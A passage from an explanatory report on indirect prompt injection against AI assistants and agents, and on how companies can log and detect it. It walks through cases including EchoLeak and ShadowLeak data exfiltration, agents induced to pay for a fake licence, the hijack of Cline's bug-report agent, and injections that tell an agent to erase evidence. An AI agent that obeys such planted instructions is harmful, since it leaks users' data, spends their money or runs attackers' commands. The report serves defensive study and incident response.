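Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which tried to fix it in April but found related problems in May. Microsoft then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Aim published its findings and Microsoft released an advisory (CVE-2025-32711). Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called five months very long for such a repair. He said one reason was that Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

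Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak, a flaw in a widely used product, had not affected any customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's position more cautiously, as no known exploitation. This weaker claim is easier to support, because an attack that hides its source may leave little for an investigator to find. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

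It also wasn't the first flaw of this kind in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which sent the data out if the victim clicked it. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, six months before Aim found an attack that needed no click. A customer who had tested the first fix would have correctly found that it worked and still been vulnerable.

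An advisory like this gives a company that uses Copilot a reason to reopen its deployment decision, even though Microsoft has already fixed the flaw. The company can't retest Microsoft's servers, but it can reconsider which files the assistant needs to access.

### Attacks on live websites and tools for sale

Researchers created EchoLeak. To find out what other people are trying, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known injection phrases and checked the matches. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

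More than half of these prompt injections tried to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them produce nonsense, and about 4,000 tried to stop them from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system prompt. Many of the injections therefore come from website owners who want to keep AI crawlers away.

Khodayari and colleagues then gave 13 models 100 of the injections in four page formats and asked them to summarise each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. Some of the low rates are misleading because long pages exceeded what certain models could process, so those runs failed. The models had no tools to misuse, so the results show how often they obeyed injections but don't measure harm.

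The search also couldn't find injections behind a login, in unfamiliar wording or on pages that show hostile text only to AI agents, and it missed most injections in languages other than English. But the injections it did find tend to stay in place. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then.

Google ran a similar search and found that injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count, so the increase may amount to only a few pages. Most of the injections it found were pranks and experiments, and it saw little sign that criminals were using the more advanced methods researchers had published.

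Security companies have reported more deliberate attempts. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the firm Zscaler found a fake software manual that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. A second site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. When Zscaler tested its own agent on the manual with 26 models, four of them paid. The attempt was real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, and the report identifies no victim.

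Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools advertised on criminal forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, web pages and calendar invitations with hidden injections. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it. This is relevant to the inbox assistant, whose developer switched off invitations because nobody had tested them. The advertisements make an attempt through an invitation more likely, but don't show how often one would succeed.

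Zscaler, Proofpoint and Aim all sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when customers worry. Their reports are good evidence that attempts exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Proofpoint itself plays down the present danger. It writes that most reporting still comes from research, and suggests that criminals have little reason to switch from deceiving people, which works so well.

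### When an outsider reports a flaw

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, suffered a real attack. On 21 December 2025, it set up an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with an account could file a report, so the company had combined a new source of untrusted text with an agent that could run commands on the machine processing the reports.

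Eleven days later, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline that the title of a bug report could hijack the agent. The agent shared temporary files with the process that publishes Cline's software, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could reach that process and steal the publishing credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) admits that the company did nothing about the warning until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes.

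By that time, someone had probably stolen the credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an outside analysis, dates the theft to 27 January, 26 days after Khan's warning. Cline also deleted the wrong credential during the clean-up. The management page it checked listed no active credentials, but the page didn't show the stolen one. On 17 February, an unknown person used the stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the agent software OpenClaw.

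The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites roughly 4,000 downloads, but automated systems also download such packages, so the number of people affected is uncertain. Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data, and according to the outside analysis, a security demonstration is more likely than a criminal campaign. Still, people received an agent they had not asked for, with full access to their computers, and some companies ban that agent from work machines.

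The warning should have reopened the decision on 1 January. In a risk record, a credible report of this kind changes the route's status from "not tested" to "tested and failed", and the owner then has to decide whether to switch the feature off during the repair. This works only if somebody reads the reports. Cline has since begun setting up a formal process with response deadlines and active monitoring of its security mailbox. It also limits future automation of this kind to reading, so that it cannot run commands.

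Other companies can learn from the case through incident databases. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database collects five reports on it, including Cline's own statements. Developers who read the entry can check whether any of their agents both read text from strangers and run commands. If one does, they have reason to test it now instead of waiting for the next scheduled review.

These databases are less useful for estimating how often attacks happen. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the first one reported, and Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring. Labels also vary. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's record of EchoLeak, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), uses the older category of command injection, so a search for the newer category covering LLM prompts would miss it.

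### What to log

A company can't rely on outsiders to notice every attack. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output, its tool calls and its requests to other software. Staff also need to know what normal use looks like. For the inbox assistant, a useful log would contain each message as the model received it, the assistant's reply, every tool call with its details and result, and the configuration at the time.

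Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to make an injection work. Suppose the mail software blocks five messages to the same unknown address in one afternoon. Nothing has leaked, so a log of completed actions would look normal. But the blocked calls show that somebody's emails are getting past the classifier and controlling the model, and the sender may next try something the address block doesn't cover.

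This early warning fails if the attacker practises elsewhere, because the victim's log then shows only the finished attack.

Logs can also miss a successful attack, for several reasons:

- The data may leave from somewhere the company doesn't monitor. In the ShadowLeak attack of 2025, researchers used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or the company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August.
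- The log may record what a person would see instead of what the model read. About 70% of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.
- The attacker may try to remove the evidence. One invitation from the tools that Proofpoint examined asked the agent to delete the injected text afterwards, so the log should be somewhere the agent can't change it.
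- The harm may involve no tool call. If a hostile email makes the assistant leave a warning out of a summary, every logged action is normal, and only a comparison of the summary with the original mail would reveal the problem.

Rao and colleagues also mention that logging across distributed systems is difficult. If one supplier runs the model, another the mailbox and a third the classifier, an investigator may have to match three incomplete records.

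Full logging raises privacy concerns, which also came up at NIST's workshops, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. A complete record of the inbox assistant's input duplicates everyone's mail, including messages from people who have never heard of the assistant, and gives thieves another target. A company could keep the full text for a few weeks and the tool calls for longer, and let staff open the text only when investigating an alert. But an attack discovered after six months may then be impossible to reconstruct.

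### Does a year without incidents show that the risk is low?

Suppose the company knows of no successful attack on the inbox assistant after its first year. If it would have noticed every success, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of about three expected successes a year. If it would have noticed only one in ten, the limit is about 30. (In general, it is three divided by the share that the company would notice, provided the attacks succeed independently.)

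The company may notice only a small share of successful attacks, because many are covert. It can estimate that share by running harmless attacks on the live product without telling the security team, then counting how many the team notices. The estimate will be too high if real attackers hide their work better than the testers do.

A quiet year may also mean that few people tried. The web searches found very little serious data theft, and if criminals still prefer to deceive people directly, most assistants may have faced no capable attacker. The risk that year would then have been low because of the attackers' habits rather than the product's defences. Google expects web injections to become more numerous and sophisticated. If the company instead finds 200 serious attempts in its logs, all of which failed, it has learned something about its defences, at least against attackers of that quality.

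The company can also search for harm directly. After the attack, Cline checked the releases it had published through four channels between 21 December and 17 February against its source code and publishing records, and found no other unauthorised version. A check like this is much stronger evidence than a lack of complaints. The inbox assistant's developer could similarly compare sent messages with users' requests and look for archived warnings that nobody opened. Misleading summaries are harder to find, because the developer can check them only if the company kept copies.
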